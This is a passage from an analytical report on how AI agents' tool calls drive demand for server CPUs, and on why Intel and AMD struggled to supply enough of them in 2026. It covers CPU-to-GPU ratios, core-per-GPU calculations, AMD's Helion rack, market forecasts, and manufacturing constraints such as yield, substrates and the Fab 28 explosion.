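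A slow model spreads out agents' tool calls over time. When the model responds faster, more agents start their tests at the same moment and compete for the same cores. With two cores, the tools hit their CPU limit in 78% of measured intervals at the model's original speed, but in only 41% when the model was three times slower. A company that buys faster GPUs may therefore run short of CPU capacity, even if it had enough before.

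### Tool time and CPU work

The biggest weakness of all these percentages is that they measure time, not how much CPU capacity is used. A ten-second download of a software library adds as much to tool time as a ten-second compilation. But the compilation may keep one or more cores fully busy throughout, while the download may leave the processor almost idle as it waits for data from the network. During that wait, the core can work for someone else.

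Choi and colleagues recorded both quantities. The middle column here covers only tools that ran on their own machine, and the last column is averaged over the whole task, including the waits:

| Task | Time in local tools | Average CPU use |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 62% | 86% |
| Coding | 39% | 22% |
| Web search | 10.5% | 14% |

Web search was among the slowest tasks but used the least CPU, because it spent about half its time waiting for other companies' web services. Retrieval, by contrast, used the CPU heavily. Coding kept the processor much less busy than might be expected from the time it spent running tools.

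Zheng and colleagues found even lower average CPU use for Claude Code, at 13.2% of a single core over an average run of 5.8 minutes with one model, and 7.6% over 10.8 minutes with the other. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate of roughly 45 to 50 seconds of one core at full load per task. They did not run a plain chatbot for comparison, but this is still likely to be far more than a chatbot answer needs, since the host CPU's tasks for one answer are short and the GPU does the rest. In their tests, a machine running many agents would have run out of memory well before CPU capacity.

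An experiment by Adiletta and colleagues also suggests that much of the time spent outside the model is not spent on calculation. They replayed 39 command-line tasks on an Intel desktop processor, subtracted the model's time and varied the speed of the cores. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz reduced the median time per task from 12.05 seconds to 10.28. It would have fallen to about 5.5 seconds if all of it had depended on core speed, so the result suggests that only about a quarter did. The rest could include waits for memory as well as for disks and networks, so it may not all have been idle time. Giving a single agent four cores instead of one made hardly any difference.

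But waiting can also be a sign that there are too few CPUs. Eibschitz Segal, in *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, an article for Intel, cites an analysis of 739 Claude Code conversations. Processing and waiting on the CPU side took less than 1% of the total time when the system handled one request, and up to 15% when it handled 32 at once. Most of the increase came from scheduling and queues. A queued request uses no processor time, but it may be waiting because other requests are using all of it. Latency figures don't distinguish this wait from a slow download.

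Low averages also hide short bursts of heavy use. *AgentLens* (2026) looked only at the periods when a tool was running and found that most calls were CPU-intensive in nine of the ten agent frameworks it covered. Zheng and colleagues saw use peak above 175% of one core, which means a tool was using at least two cores at once. The Microsoft and Texas researchers found the same pattern of long quiet periods followed by sharp peaks, according to Network World. An operator who plans for the average will need few processors per agent, but users will wait whenever several agents start their tests together.

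## How many CPUs does a data centre running agents need?

Chip companies tend to answer this with the ratio of installed CPUs to GPUs. In April 2026 Tan said the ratio was moving from 1 to 8 towards 1 to 4, and might reach 1 to 1. An owner of 100,000 GPUs would have 12,500 CPUs at 1 to 8 and 100,000 at 1 to 1. But people who quote the ratio often don't say which CPUs they counted, and the same building can have several ratios depending on which are included.

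### What the ratio counts

Helios, AMD's rack for large AI models, holds 72 GPUs and 18 Venice CPUs, with four GPUs and one CPU in each tray, according to AMD's brochure. All 18 are host CPUs. Any CPU-only servers the owner adds to run agents' sandboxes would raise the number of CPUs per GPU in the data centre, but they aren't counted in the rack's ratio.

In slides from July, AMD (2026) listed three sources of CPU demand from agents: host CPUs in GPU servers, sandbox servers, and general-purpose servers for websites, applications, databases and storage. Demand for general-purpose servers is the hardest to attribute to agents. When an agent looks up an invoice, it adds a little work for the accounts database, but the company already owned that server and its staff use it too.

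Suppose a data centre has ten Helios racks, 144 CPUs for sandboxes and 396 CPUs in general-purpose servers. (Only the Helios figures are real.)

| CPUs counted | CPUs | GPUs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host CPUs only | 180 | 720 | 1 to 4 |
| Host and sandbox CPUs | 324 | 720 | 1 to 2.2 |
| All CPUs in the building | 720 | 720 | 1 to 1 |

An executive could quote any of these ratios truthfully.

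A second problem with counting chips is that some have far more cores than others. AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* (2026) compares server processors with between 88 cores (Nvidia's Vera) and 256 (AMD's largest Venice). A company that replaces two 128-core Xeons with one 256-core Venice halves its CPU-to-GPU ratio but keeps the same number of cores.

### The claimed move towards 1 to 1

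Tan mentioned the ratio in the prepared remarks that Intel published for its April earnings call, and gave numbers when analysts asked questions. MarketBeat quotes him describing a change from "1 to 8" towards "1 to 4", and potentially "towards parity or even better". He cited feedback from customers.

Futurum's *Intel Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Point to Agentic CPU Demand* (2026) explains the same numbers differently. It reports that Intel's management gave CPU-to-GPU ratios of roughly 1 to 8 for training, 1 to 4 for inference, and closer to 1 to 1 for agents. The ratios would then describe three kinds of work, and the overall ratio would depend on the mix. A company that used half its GPUs for training at 1 to 8 and half for agents at 1 to 1 would need about 56 CPUs per 100 GPUs, or 1 to 1.8.

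Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, starts from a lower ratio. *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Su as saying that the industry expects to go from 16 accelerators per CPU to 4, and "eventually 1:1". Accelerators here include GPUs and custom AI chips.

| Who | Earlier or training | Now or inference | Later or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
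| Tan, Intel (MarketBeat) | 1 to 8 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 or more CPUs |
| Intel's management (Futurum) | 1 to 8 | 1 to 4 | Near 1 to 1 |
| Lian Jye Su, Omdia (Thomas) | 1 to 16 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 |

Intel's and Omdia's starting points differ by a factor of two, which suggests that the two companies were counting different machines. The middle figure, 1 to 4, dates back to at least 2022, when Nvidia began selling the DGX H100, a server with two Xeons and eight GPUs. Helios has the same ratio four years later, even though AMD designed it when agents were spreading quickly. If data centres do reach 1 to 1, most of the extra CPUs will probably be in separate servers.

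At least one operator uses far more than one CPU per GPU. *SwarmX* (2026), a study of how to schedule agents' work, describes a production cluster with several million CPU cores and nearly 1,000 GPUs, or thousands of cores per GPU. Adiletta and colleagues cite the cluster as having nearly one million cores, which would still be about 1,000 per GPU, or four of AMD's largest chips. The cluster runs coding agents, research agents and video generation. Some of its agents may call models in other data centres, and the count would leave out the GPUs there, so this ratio should not be treated as typical.

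### Working out cores per GPU

A data centre's own workload is a better guide to how many CPUs it needs than an industry ratio. CPU work can be measured in core-seconds. One core-second is one core fully busy for one second, so a test suite that keeps four cores busy for 30 seconds uses 120 core-seconds.

Each GPU lets agents complete a certain number of tasks an hour. Multiplying that by the core-seconds per task gives the CPU work the GPU creates every hour. One core can supply at most 3,600 core-seconds an hour, but the operator will plan to use only part of that, because agents' tool calls come in bursts. So

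cores per GPU = tasks per GPU per hour × core-seconds per task ÷ (3,600 × average CPU utilisation)

Suppose agents complete 600 tasks per GPU per hour, each task takes 120 core-seconds, and the cores are busy 40% of the time. The tasks need 72,000 core-seconds an hour and each core supplies 1,440, so the data centre needs 50 cores per GPU. If the cores are busy 20% of the time, it needs 100.

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the number of CPUs needed depends on the choice of chip. The next table uses the core counts AMD gives and treats all cores as equally fast, although their speeds differ.

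| Processor | Cores | GPUs per CPU at 50 cores per GPU | GPUs per CPU at 100 cores per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 256 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 (Turin) | 192 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

With the same agents and GPUs, the ratio ranges from about one CPU per five GPUs to slightly more than one CPU per GPU. Host CPUs and general-purpose servers would add to this.

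The formula also shows why the ratio can rise even when the agents don't change. If a faster GPU, or a smaller model on the same GPU, doubles the number of tasks completed per hour, that GPU needs twice as many CPU cores.

Few real measurements of core-seconds per task are available. The coding runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded used roughly 45 to 50 core-seconds each, as estimated earlier from their averages. If each GPU handled 600 such tasks an hour and the CPUs ran at 40% utilisation, a data centre would need about 20 cores per GPU.

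Measurements by Choi and colleagues suggest a lower figure. Their coding tasks took 21.5 to 95.4 seconds on average, depending on the benchmark, and used about 22% of a core over that time. Multiplying the two gives 5 to 21 core-seconds per task, which is a rough estimate because the 22% is an average across all three benchmarks.

Some tasks need far more. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, by Chaokun Chang and colleagues, includes a task in which an agent installs KLEE, a program for analysing other software. The task had 16 CPUs reserved for it and took 54 seconds on average, so it could have used up to 864 core-seconds. A GPU handling 600 such tasks an hour would need up to 360 cores.

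| Task | Core-seconds | Cores per GPU at 40% utilisation | Cores per GPU at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' coding runs | About 48 | 20 | 40 |
| Invented example | 120 | 50 | 100 |
| KLEE installation | Up to 864 | Up to 360 | Up to 720 |

All three rows assume 600 tasks per GPU per hour, which in practice would vary with the task as well.

### How many cores can one agent use?

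Giving a single agent more cores may hardly speed it up. In the experiment Adiletta and colleagues posted in November 2026, going from one core to four made the median task only 3% to 5% faster, and going from four to eight brought no clear improvement. They suggest that a single agent's work may be highly sequential. The agent usually has to see the result of one command before choosing the next, and many commands can use only one core.

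Choi and colleagues, by contrast, found that going from two cores to eight made document retrieval 13 times as fast on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The same change made web search only 1.04 times as fast, a smaller gain than the 1.88-fold speedup for coding described earlier.

The difference arises mainly because Choi and colleagues ran many overlapping requests on the eight cores, rather than one agent. HotpotQA agents also tended to run about two searches at once, and each search kept a core busy.

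Quadrupling the number of cores can make a fixed piece of work at most four times as fast, so much of the 13-fold gain must have come from shorter queues or less interference between requests. Suppose a new request arrives every two seconds and each needs five core-seconds of work, an average of 2.5 core-seconds per second. Two cores can do only two core-seconds of work per second, so the queue and the average wait keep growing. Eight cores would be busy less than a third of the time, and most requests would start at once.

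Choi and colleagues also got part of the improvement without adding cores. When they capped the number of simultaneous searches at the number of cores, HotpotQA tasks finished 3.23 times as fast on average. The same cap made coding tasks take 2.76 times as long, because commands that could have overlapped had to wait.

More CPU cores don't help when something else is the limit. In BigCodeBench, one of the three coding benchmarks, agents wrote so much to disk that the disk was close to its maximum speed even at the lowest request rate.

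Chang and colleagues tested coding agents with much larger allocations. They ran ten tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in sandboxes with between 8 and 96 cores. For the three tasks whose results they show, more cores shortened the time spent in the sandbox. This is compatible with the results of Adiletta and colleagues, who also used Terminal-Bench but selected tasks differently. Chang and colleagues deliberately picked tasks with computationally heavy code execution, such as compiling, which a computer can often split among many cores. Adiletta and colleagues kept the 39 of 47 tasks that their model had completed without an error of its own.

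In another test, Chang and colleagues ran eight copies of the KLEE task at once. The task took an average of 54 seconds when each sandbox had 16 CPUs to itself, and 66 seconds, or 22% longer, when the eight sandboxes shared all 128 CPUs. The sandboxes may have been competing for processor time, for the cache (a small, fast memory inside the chip) or for access to main memory, but the experiment doesn't show which, and it covers only one task.

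| Study | Work tested | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiletta and colleagues | One coding agent | 1 core to 4 | 1.03–1.05 times as fast |
| Choi and colleagues | Many retrieval requests | 2 shared cores to 8 | 13 times as fast |
| Choi and colleagues | Many web-search requests | 2 shared cores to 8 | 1.04 times as fast |
| Choi and colleagues | Many coding requests | 2 shared cores to 8 | 1.88 times as fast |
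| Chang and colleagues | Eight installation tasks | 16 reserved CPUs each to 128 shared | 1.22 times as slow |

Separate cores do not remove the interference completely. When Adiletta and colleagues ran eight agents with one core each, the median task took about 20% longer than when one agent ran alone on one core. The eight agents still shared the connection to memory and part of the cache. An operator who doubles the number of cores may therefore get somewhat less than double the number of agents.

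Core speed mattered more than core count in these tests. Raising the clock from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made tasks 15% faster for one agent and 34% faster for eight. For eight agents, the median time fell from 17.4 seconds to 13.4 as the clock rose to 4.5 gigahertz, and the last gigahertz saved another 0.4 seconds.

This may matter for server chips, which usually run more slowly than desktop ones. A 64-core Xeon with closely related cores reaches at most 3.9 gigahertz, according to Adiletta and colleagues, so it runs in the range where extra speed still helped. But they tested only coding tasks on a desktop processor and simulated the GPU's delays, so the same percentages may not hold in a data centre.

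Operators also have to decide how much CPU capacity to reserve for each agent. For the agents tested in *Beyond Energy* (2026), a study of the environmental cost of running language models, researchers gave each container 1.5 logical cores and 12 gigabytes of memory, based on the use they had observed. (A logical core is the same thing as a thread, and the server chips from AMD discussed here have two per physical core.)

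That is more than ten times the average CPU use that Zheng and colleagues measured with one of their models, 13.2% of a core. The two studies used different agents, but the comparison shows how many more cores an operator could need if it reserved capacity for each agent. If each GPU supported 600 of Zheng and colleagues' 5.8-minute runs an hour, about 58 agents would be active per GPU at any time. Reserving 1.5 logical cores for each agent would take 87 cores, compared with 19 if the agents shared cores at 40% utilisation. The agents would also need almost 700 gigabytes of memory per GPU, so the number of servers the operator needs could depend on memory.

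Reserved cores would sit idle even more of the time in everyday use. Chang and colleagues examined 35,037 sessions of a commercial coding agent from one day. In the median session, the model and tools were working 20% of the time, and the rest was pauses, such as waiting for a person to approve something. If every open session kept its own cores, utilisation would be well below 20%.

### AMD's Helion rack

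AMD announced Helion, a rack design for this kind of work, in October 2026. Killian (2026) reports in *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores* that server makers can build from the design and that customers can install the racks alone or next to Helios GPU racks. Thomas reports that Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo have backed the design.

The published maximums differ slightly. In October, AMD said a CPU-only rack holds up to 32,768 cores, which is 128 chips with 256 cores each. In November, Lisa Su told analysts that a rack holds up to 144 Venice processors, according to Kovar. With the largest chips, that would be 36,864 cores and 73,728 threads, which fits her figure of nearly 74,000 threads. AMD may have raised the maximum, or the two figures may describe different layouts.

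Thomas gives two separate examples of the rack, a CPU-only version with 32,768 cores for hyperscalers and an all-in-one version with 16 GPUs for other businesses. Some descriptions combine the two. *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* (Udinmwen, 2026), for example, describes one rack with up to 32,768 cores and 16 GPUs.

Udinmwen noticed that AMD's slides left out power and cooling. In other material, AMD uses 400 watts for a 256-core Venice in one comparison and 600 in another, so 144 of them would draw roughly 58 to 86 kilowatts before memory, networking and fans. For comparison, Schneider Electric's reference design for Helios racks is rated at 246 kilowatts, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026). AMD told Thomas's publication that Helion supports both air and liquid cooling.

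At 50 cores per GPU, one full Helion rack could run the sandboxes for about 737 GPUs, or ten Helios racks. At 100 cores per GPU, it could run them for about five Helios racks.

Eight Helios racks contain 576 GPUs and 144 host CPUs, so to reach a ratio of 1 to 1, the owner would have to add 432 CPUs, or three full Helion racks. With 256-core chips, the added CPUs would provide 192 sandbox cores per GPU. Keeping those cores 40% busy would take about 580 agents at once for every GPU, if the agents were like those Zheng and colleagues recorded. If the tasks were as heavy as the KLEE installation, completing only about 320 per GPU per hour would keep the cores equally busy. A ratio of 1 to 1 is therefore plausible for a service that constantly builds and tests large programs, but it looks excessive for lighter coding work.

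Putting sandboxes in their own racks lets an owner buy CPUs and GPUs in whatever proportion the work requires. It also sends more data across the network between them. Analysts told Thomas that this could complicate installation and use up some of the savings. Kanishka Chauhan of the research firm Gartner considered the design less novel, saying CPUs already handled much of the work around AI models.

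### What the market forecasts assume

Arm, AMD and Intel have all forecast fast growth in server CPU sales. Arm expects the market to grow from $24 billion to more than $100 billion in about five years. AMD earlier forecast a market of over $120 billion in 2030, and Intel has reportedly forecast $200 billion within five years. All three sell server CPUs, and a larger expected market makes them more attractive to investors.

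AMD has since raised its forecast. Its brochure *CPU demand is exploding thanks largely to agentic AI*, from earlier in 2026, says the market will "roughly quadruple by 2030". If that means growth to $120 billion, the market started at about $30 billion. By July, AMD was forecasting more than $200 billion for 2030, according to TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*. An increase of two thirds within months suggests that AMD itself found the market very hard to predict.

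The yearly growth each forecast implies is

growth = (final value ÷ starting value)^(1/years) − 1

On Arm's figures, the market would have to grow by 33% a year for five years to go from $24 billion to $100 billion.

| Forecast | Starting value | Final value | Implied yearly growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | $24 billion | Over $100 billion | At least 33% |
| AMD, earlier in 2026 | About $30 billion (inferred) | Over $120 billion | About 32% |
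| AMD, July 2026 | About $30 billion (inferred) | Over $200 billion | At least 46% |
| Intel | $24–30 billion (assumed) | $200 billion | 46–53% |

The AMD rows use 2025 as the starting year. If AMD was counting from 2026 instead, the same forecasts would require growth of about 41% and 61% a year.

These forecasts cover spending on all server CPUs, not the number of chips that agents need. Spending can also grow partly because prices rise. If it grew by 33% while prices rose by 10%, the quantity sold would have grown by only about 21%.

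AMD's brochure also gives weak evidence for how much agents use CPUs. It cites the Georgia Tech and Intel study for its claim that tools and coordination take 50–90% of an agent's total running time, but the study's revised results start at about 12%.

In the brochure, AMD says a company with 1,000 employees could conceivably make hundreds of thousands of agent requests a day. If the company made 300,000 requests over an eight-hour day, with each using 50 core-seconds and the cores running at 40% utilisation, the formula gives about 1,300 cores for the sandboxes, or five of AMD's largest chips.

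For 100 million office workers, that would be about 500,000 chips. At $14,904 each, the price used on AMD's product page, they would cost roughly $7.5 billion, and the owners would not have to replace them every year. But if each request took 864 core-seconds, as the KLEE task did, the bill would be nearly $130 billion. Host CPUs and busier databases would add to both totals. Whether agents could support a $200 billion market depends heavily on how much computing each request needs, and the available measurements differ by a factor of more than ten.

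## Why could Intel and AMD not make enough CPUs, and when might they?

Intel's older production lines were full, and output from its newer ones was growing more slowly than orders. AMD needed more wafers from TSMC, but so did makers of AI chips. Both companies also needed substrates and other parts that were scarce across the industry.

### Intel 7, Intel 3 and Intel 18A

On its October 2025 earnings call, Intel said that capacity was tight on its Intel 10 and Intel 7 nodes and that it would not add more. Intel 7 is a refined version of Intel's 10-nanometre process, and executives still call its products 10-nanometre chips. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) lists four families of these chips: Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids, which are the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, and Alder Lake and Raptor Lake, which are PC chips. In February, customers in China were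 waiting up to six months for those Xeons.

Intel probably expected demand for Intel 7 chips to fade. New machines take years to pay for themselves, and many buyers would have moved to newer processors before then. Without new machines, Intel could make more Intel 7 chips only by increasing the output of the machines it already had.

The table lists each processor under the node that makes its cores.

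| Node | Server chips | PC chips | Main limits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon | Alder Lake, Raptor Lake | No new capacity planned, and a plant shutdown in October |
| Intel 3 | Xeon 6 | A few laptop chips | Yield, cycle time and substrates |
| Intel 18A | Xeon 6+ | Core Ultra Series 3, Core Series 3 | New node still building up volume, and substrates for Xeon 6+ |

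The newer Xeons also contain dies from older nodes. Xeon 6 has Intel 7 dies for its connections to the rest of the server. Xeon 6+ stacks 18A core dies on Intel 3 base dies and also uses Intel 7 dies for the connections. Intel therefore needs working dies from all three nodes to finish a Xeon 6+.

Intel 18A improved fastest. According to Intel, 18A output in the second quarter of 2026 was about 25% above target and more than 50% higher than in the first. The cost of the main version of Panther Lake (sold as Core Ultra Series 3) had fallen by roughly half since January. The cost of a good die is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of good dies on it, so yield would have had to double to halve the cost by itself. Intel also credited shorter cycle times and larger volumes, so yield probably rose by less than that.

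Most of this helped PCs first, because Intel only launched Xeon 6+ in the second quarter. When PC demand weakened later in the year, Intel could in principle use more of its Intel 7 and 18A wafers for server chips, since it makes both PC and server chips on each node. That would do little to increase the supply of Xeon 6, whose cores are made on Intel 3.

### How yield and cycle time affect output

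A factory's weekly output of working dies is

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Suppose a factory finishes 1,000 wafers a week, each with room for 100 dies. The last column shows how many extra wafers a week it would need to get the same increase without improving its yield.

| Yield | Good dies a week | Increase from the row above | Equivalent in extra wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | – | – |
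| 60% | 60,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 70% | 70,000 | 17% | 167 |
| 80% | 80,000 | 14% | 143 |

Each increase of ten percentage points in yield adds 10,000 dies, but this is a smaller percentage gain as yield rises. Output from a new node can therefore grow quickly at first, while a mature node has less room to improve. Intel doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders can't tell where its nodes would fall in this table.

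By contrast, a shorter cycle time raises output only temporarily unless the factory also starts more wafers. If the factory starts 1,000 wafers a week and cuts its cycle time from 13 weeks to 12, one week's worth of wafers comes out early. Output for that quarter rises from 13,000 wafers to 14,000, or by 7.7%, and then returns to 13,000. The factory may be able to start more wafers if its limit is the number of unfinished wafers it can handle at once. With 13,000 in the building and a 12-week cycle, it could finish 1,083 a week instead of 1,000. Shorter cycles also let engineers see the results of a change sooner, which helps them improve the yield.

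Tan still considered yield a problem in October 2026, although Intel had reported improvements. In January he said yields matched Intel's plans but were "still below where I want them to be", according to Intel. Three months later, Intel reported better yields and cycle times, "especially on Intel 3", and credited them with part of the rise in its server profits. On 29 October, Tan named the yield and cycle time of Intel 3 among three obstacles to meeting demand. He told analysts that the node was still improving and that he was "demanding significant execution from the team", Martin reported.

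Output from all three nodes had exceeded internal targets in the second quarter, but Zinsner said the same day that demand was still growing faster than supply. A factory can beat its target and still not meet demand if the company set the target before orders rose.

Intel's first-quarter sales also included chips whose value it had earlier written down. Zinsner expected much less benefit from this in the second quarter. Selling old stock helps customers in a shortage, but it does not show how many new chips the factories can produce.

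### The substrate shortage

Another obstacle was what Tan called "an industry-wide shortage of advanced organic substrates" for EMIB, the packaging technology in Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+.

Suppose Intel has enough good dies for 100,000 processors in a month but enough substrates for only 90,000. It can finish 90,000. If better yields then give it dies for 110,000, it can still finish only 90,000, and the extra dies go into storage. Until more substrates arrive, Intel has paid to make chips it can't sell.

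Zinsner had warned in January that the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure was putting growing pressure on supplies of substrates and memory. He was then mainly worried about the effect on PCs. By July, Intel was trying to secure supplies of both, and Tan described shortages of wafers, memory and substrates as among the worst in the industry's history.

Large AI processors also need advanced substrates, so GPU orders can make Xeons scarcer. Tan didn't say how many processors Intel lost to the substrate shortage or to problems on Intel 3, so it isn't clear which reduced its output more.

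### The explosion in Israel

An explosion on 14 October killed two workers at Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, and left a third in serious condition. According to Globes, the neck of a gas cylinder exploded as workers unloaded it from a truck. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast*, noted that the plant makes chips on Intel 7, a process that was already short of capacity.

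Intel shut the plant, known as Fab 28, for about two weeks. *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* (Tom's Hardware) and *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance* (Wheatley, 2026) both report that the company expected to lose about $600 million in revenue over two quarters. Zinsner put the fourth-quarter loss at about $300 million, which leaves a similar amount for the first quarter of 2027. He called the assessment preliminary.

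On 29 October, Zinsner said Intel expected to restart production "by the end of this week". Globes took this to mean by 1 November and pointed out that he had not guaranteed it.

Restarting the machines would not immediately restore shipments. A pause alone would lose Intel about two weeks of output. Spoiled wafers would add to that loss, and Zinsner said the company was still checking which wafers it could use. A wafer that was nearly finished on 14 October would have produced chips for the fourth quarter, while one that had just entered the line would not have been ready until January. This probably explains why Intel expected to lose sales in both the fourth quarter and the next.

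The accident made the shortage worse but can't account for most of it. Intel had been short of chips for a year by then, and $300 million is only about 4% of the $7.3 billion its data centre group took in during the third quarter. The midpoint of Intel's fourth-quarter revenue forecast was $15.5 billion, compared with the $17.1 billion analysts had expected, and the accident accounts for less than a fifth of that gap. The main reason was weak PC demand.

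Still, the loss fell on a node with little slack. Tan said the shutdown would reduce fourth-quarter shipments of 10-nanometre server CPUs.

### AMD's dependence on TSMC

In February, Reuters attributed AMD's supply difficulties to TSMC, which had put orders for AI chips first and left little capacity for ordinary CPUs, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Warns China of CPU Shortages* (2026).

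But TSMC could increase its capacity for AMD. Kovar reported that AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%. Higher prices and more expensive models must account for some of the increase in sales, but AMD probably could not have doubled them without many more wafers.

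AMD also sells AI chips. It began shipping its MI455X GPU in volume in the same quarter, and TSMC makes that too. AMD's CPUs are therefore competing partly with its own GPUs for wafers, packaging and substrates.

AMD announced in April 2025 that Venice, its newest generation of server chips, would use TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2. The core dies for the previous generation, Turin, are made on TSMC's 4- and 3-nanometre processes, which belong to the same families that Nvidia uses for its Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Venice therefore competes less directly with Nvidia's chips for wafers, and more with phone chips and the MI455X, which also uses N2.

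If AMD keeps making Turin while Venice production grows, it can use more of TSMC's factories. Venice also has more cores per chip, so a buyer who mainly needs cores could buy three of the largest Venice models instead of four of the largest Turins. A new node removes only one possible bottleneck, though, because both generations still need substrates and packaging.

Su told analysts on 3 November that AMD had begun selling Venice in the third quarter and that early demand was the strongest for any new EPYC generation. She expected the first systems from computer makers by the end of the year. Cloud companies were installing the chips in the fourth quarter but planned to start renting them out in early 2027, so customers who rent servers would see little relief from Venice before then.

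Su said AMD saw a good opportunity to get more supply from its partners. In the remarks Kovar reported, she did not say when supply would catch up with demand.

AMD's sales forecast is the best clue to how many more wafers it expects to get. According to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call, AMD thought its server CPU revenue could double in 2027. Even if its average price rose by 25%, AMD would need to ship 60% more processors to double that revenue. It probably wouldn't have given investors this forecast without some promise of wafers from its suppliers, though the forecast may be too optimistic. Even if AMD's sales doubled, the shortage would continue if demand grew as fast.

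### Why extra output takes so long

凤凰网's *英特尔盘后暴跌21%，AI翻身仗遭遇压力测试* (2026), a Chinese report on Intel's results, points out that a factory can't replace lost output straight away because production takes about three months. Changing what a factory makes can take longer. When Intel moved wafers from PC to server chips in 2025, even a wafer started at the end of September would have taken at least five months on the schedule Zinsner gave in January. The move may have been gradual, with most of the extra server wafers starting later in the year.

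Adding new machines takes even longer, because a chipmaker has to order them, wait for delivery, install them in a clean room and adjust them until they produce working chips. In January, Zinsner reminded investors that Intel's spending in 2026 would support demand in "2027 and beyond". He was a little more hopeful in April, saying that most of the money was going into equipment that would support growth "this year and next".

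A new factory takes years to build, so no company could have met the demand that surprised AMD's customers in early 2026 by starting one then. Intel broke ground on a site in Ohio in 2022, and in early 2025 it postponed the start of production there to 2030 or 2031.

| Way to get more chips | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Start more wafers on existing machines | 3 months |
| Move wafers from PC to server chips | At least 5 months in Intel's case |
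| Install more machines in an existing building | Mostly the following year, on Intel's January guidance |
| Build a new factory | Several years, and 8 or more for Intel in Ohio |

Higher yields can increase CPU supply sooner, because they also raise the number of usable chips from wafers already partly finished. That is one reason Intel talked so much about yield in 2026.

### Intel's share sale and spending plans

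Intel invested $17.7 billion in 2025, before subsidies and other contributions. In January 2026 it expected to spend the same or slightly less that year, although it was already turning away sales. It raised its spending forecast in April and again in July.

| When | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Flat or slightly below 2025 | – |
| April | Flat | – |
| July | More than $20 billion | Significantly above 2026 |
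| October | About $20 billion | Another significant increase |

The October figure comes from 凤凰网 and may be a rounded version of July's. Under either figure, Intel planned to spend at least an eighth more than in 2025. By July it was placing firm orders for machines and speeding up work on clean rooms, and it said the vast majority of its 2027 spending would go to its US sites.

Intel had good reasons to hesitate. It had lost money on its factories for years, and a company that builds too much capacity still has to pay for it when demand falls. But if equipment takes until the following year to add output, the delay meant that the increase Intel announced in July 2026 could do little for customers who were waiting that autumn.

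Intel also spent heavily on a factory deal that added no machines. In the spring it bought back the 49% of its Fab 34 joint venture in Ireland that it did not own, paying about $7.7 billion in cash and borrowing another $6.5 billion. The plant makes Intel 3 wafers, and the purchase gave Intel all the profit from them instead of about half. The purchase may have been a good investment, but $14.2 billion would have covered most of a year's spending on factories and equipment.

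In August, Intel raised money by selling new shares. Martin puts the amount at $20 billion, while Blackwood (2026), in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, puts it at $23 billion. Both are probably right, because banks that manage a share sale usually have an option to buy up to 15% more, which would add $3 billion to a $20 billion sale. Tan said Intel was using the money to improve manufacturing capacity. He also expected spending on equipment and commitments to buy key components to rise significantly "over the next several quarters".

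Zinsner described 2027 as an investment year, according to 凤凰网, and Intel expected to struggle to generate free cash flow, the money left after investment. The share sale covers roughly one year of investment at the 2026 rate. To keep expanding through 2028, Intel will therefore need its server business to keep growing, or more money from elsewhere.

### Intel's forecasts compared with events

In January, Intel forecast that its supply would be tightest in the first quarter and then improve each quarter for the rest of 2026. Its revenue suggests the forecast was broadly right, at least until October.

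| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue forecast (midpoint) | Actual revenue | Difference | Data centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $12.2 billion | $13.6 billion | +11% | $5.1 billion |
| Second | $14.3 billion | $16.1 billion | +13% | $6.3 billion |
| Third | $16.3 billion | $16.5 billion | +1% | $7.3 billion |

Data centre revenue had been $4.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so it rose by 55% in nine months. Higher prices account for some of that. If average prices rose by 15%, the top of the range Nikkei reported in March, the increase after adjusting for prices would be about 35%. This is only a rough guide to growth in the number of chips sold, because buyers may have chosen more expensive models and the group also sells custom chips for other companies.

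Intel's output forecasts were too cautious in the first half of the year. In April, Zinsner said that supply would grow more slowly in the second half than he had expected in January, because so much of the improvement had come early. Intel's results fit that explanation, beating its forecasts by more than 10% in each of the first two quarters but only barely in the third.

In January, Intel predicted only that it would have more chips, which customers could easily have misread as a promise that the shortage would soon end. Intel's estimate of server demand then rose in both April and July, and by July Zinsner said that demand continued to "far outpace" supply. Unfilled orders can keep growing even as output recovers from a first-quarter low. Intel did not publish the number of unfilled orders, so its revenue can't show whether the gap was closing.

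In July, Intel expected most of its next increase in server supply to arrive near the end of the third quarter and in the fourth. Fab 28 then lost two weeks of production in October. Intel's fourth-quarter forecast still appears to allow for some growth in server revenue. It expected PC chip revenue to fall by 20%, to about $6.5 billion. If its smaller businesses again brought in about $1.1 billion, total revenue of $15.5 billion would leave roughly $7.9 billion for the data centre group, 8% more than in the third quarter.

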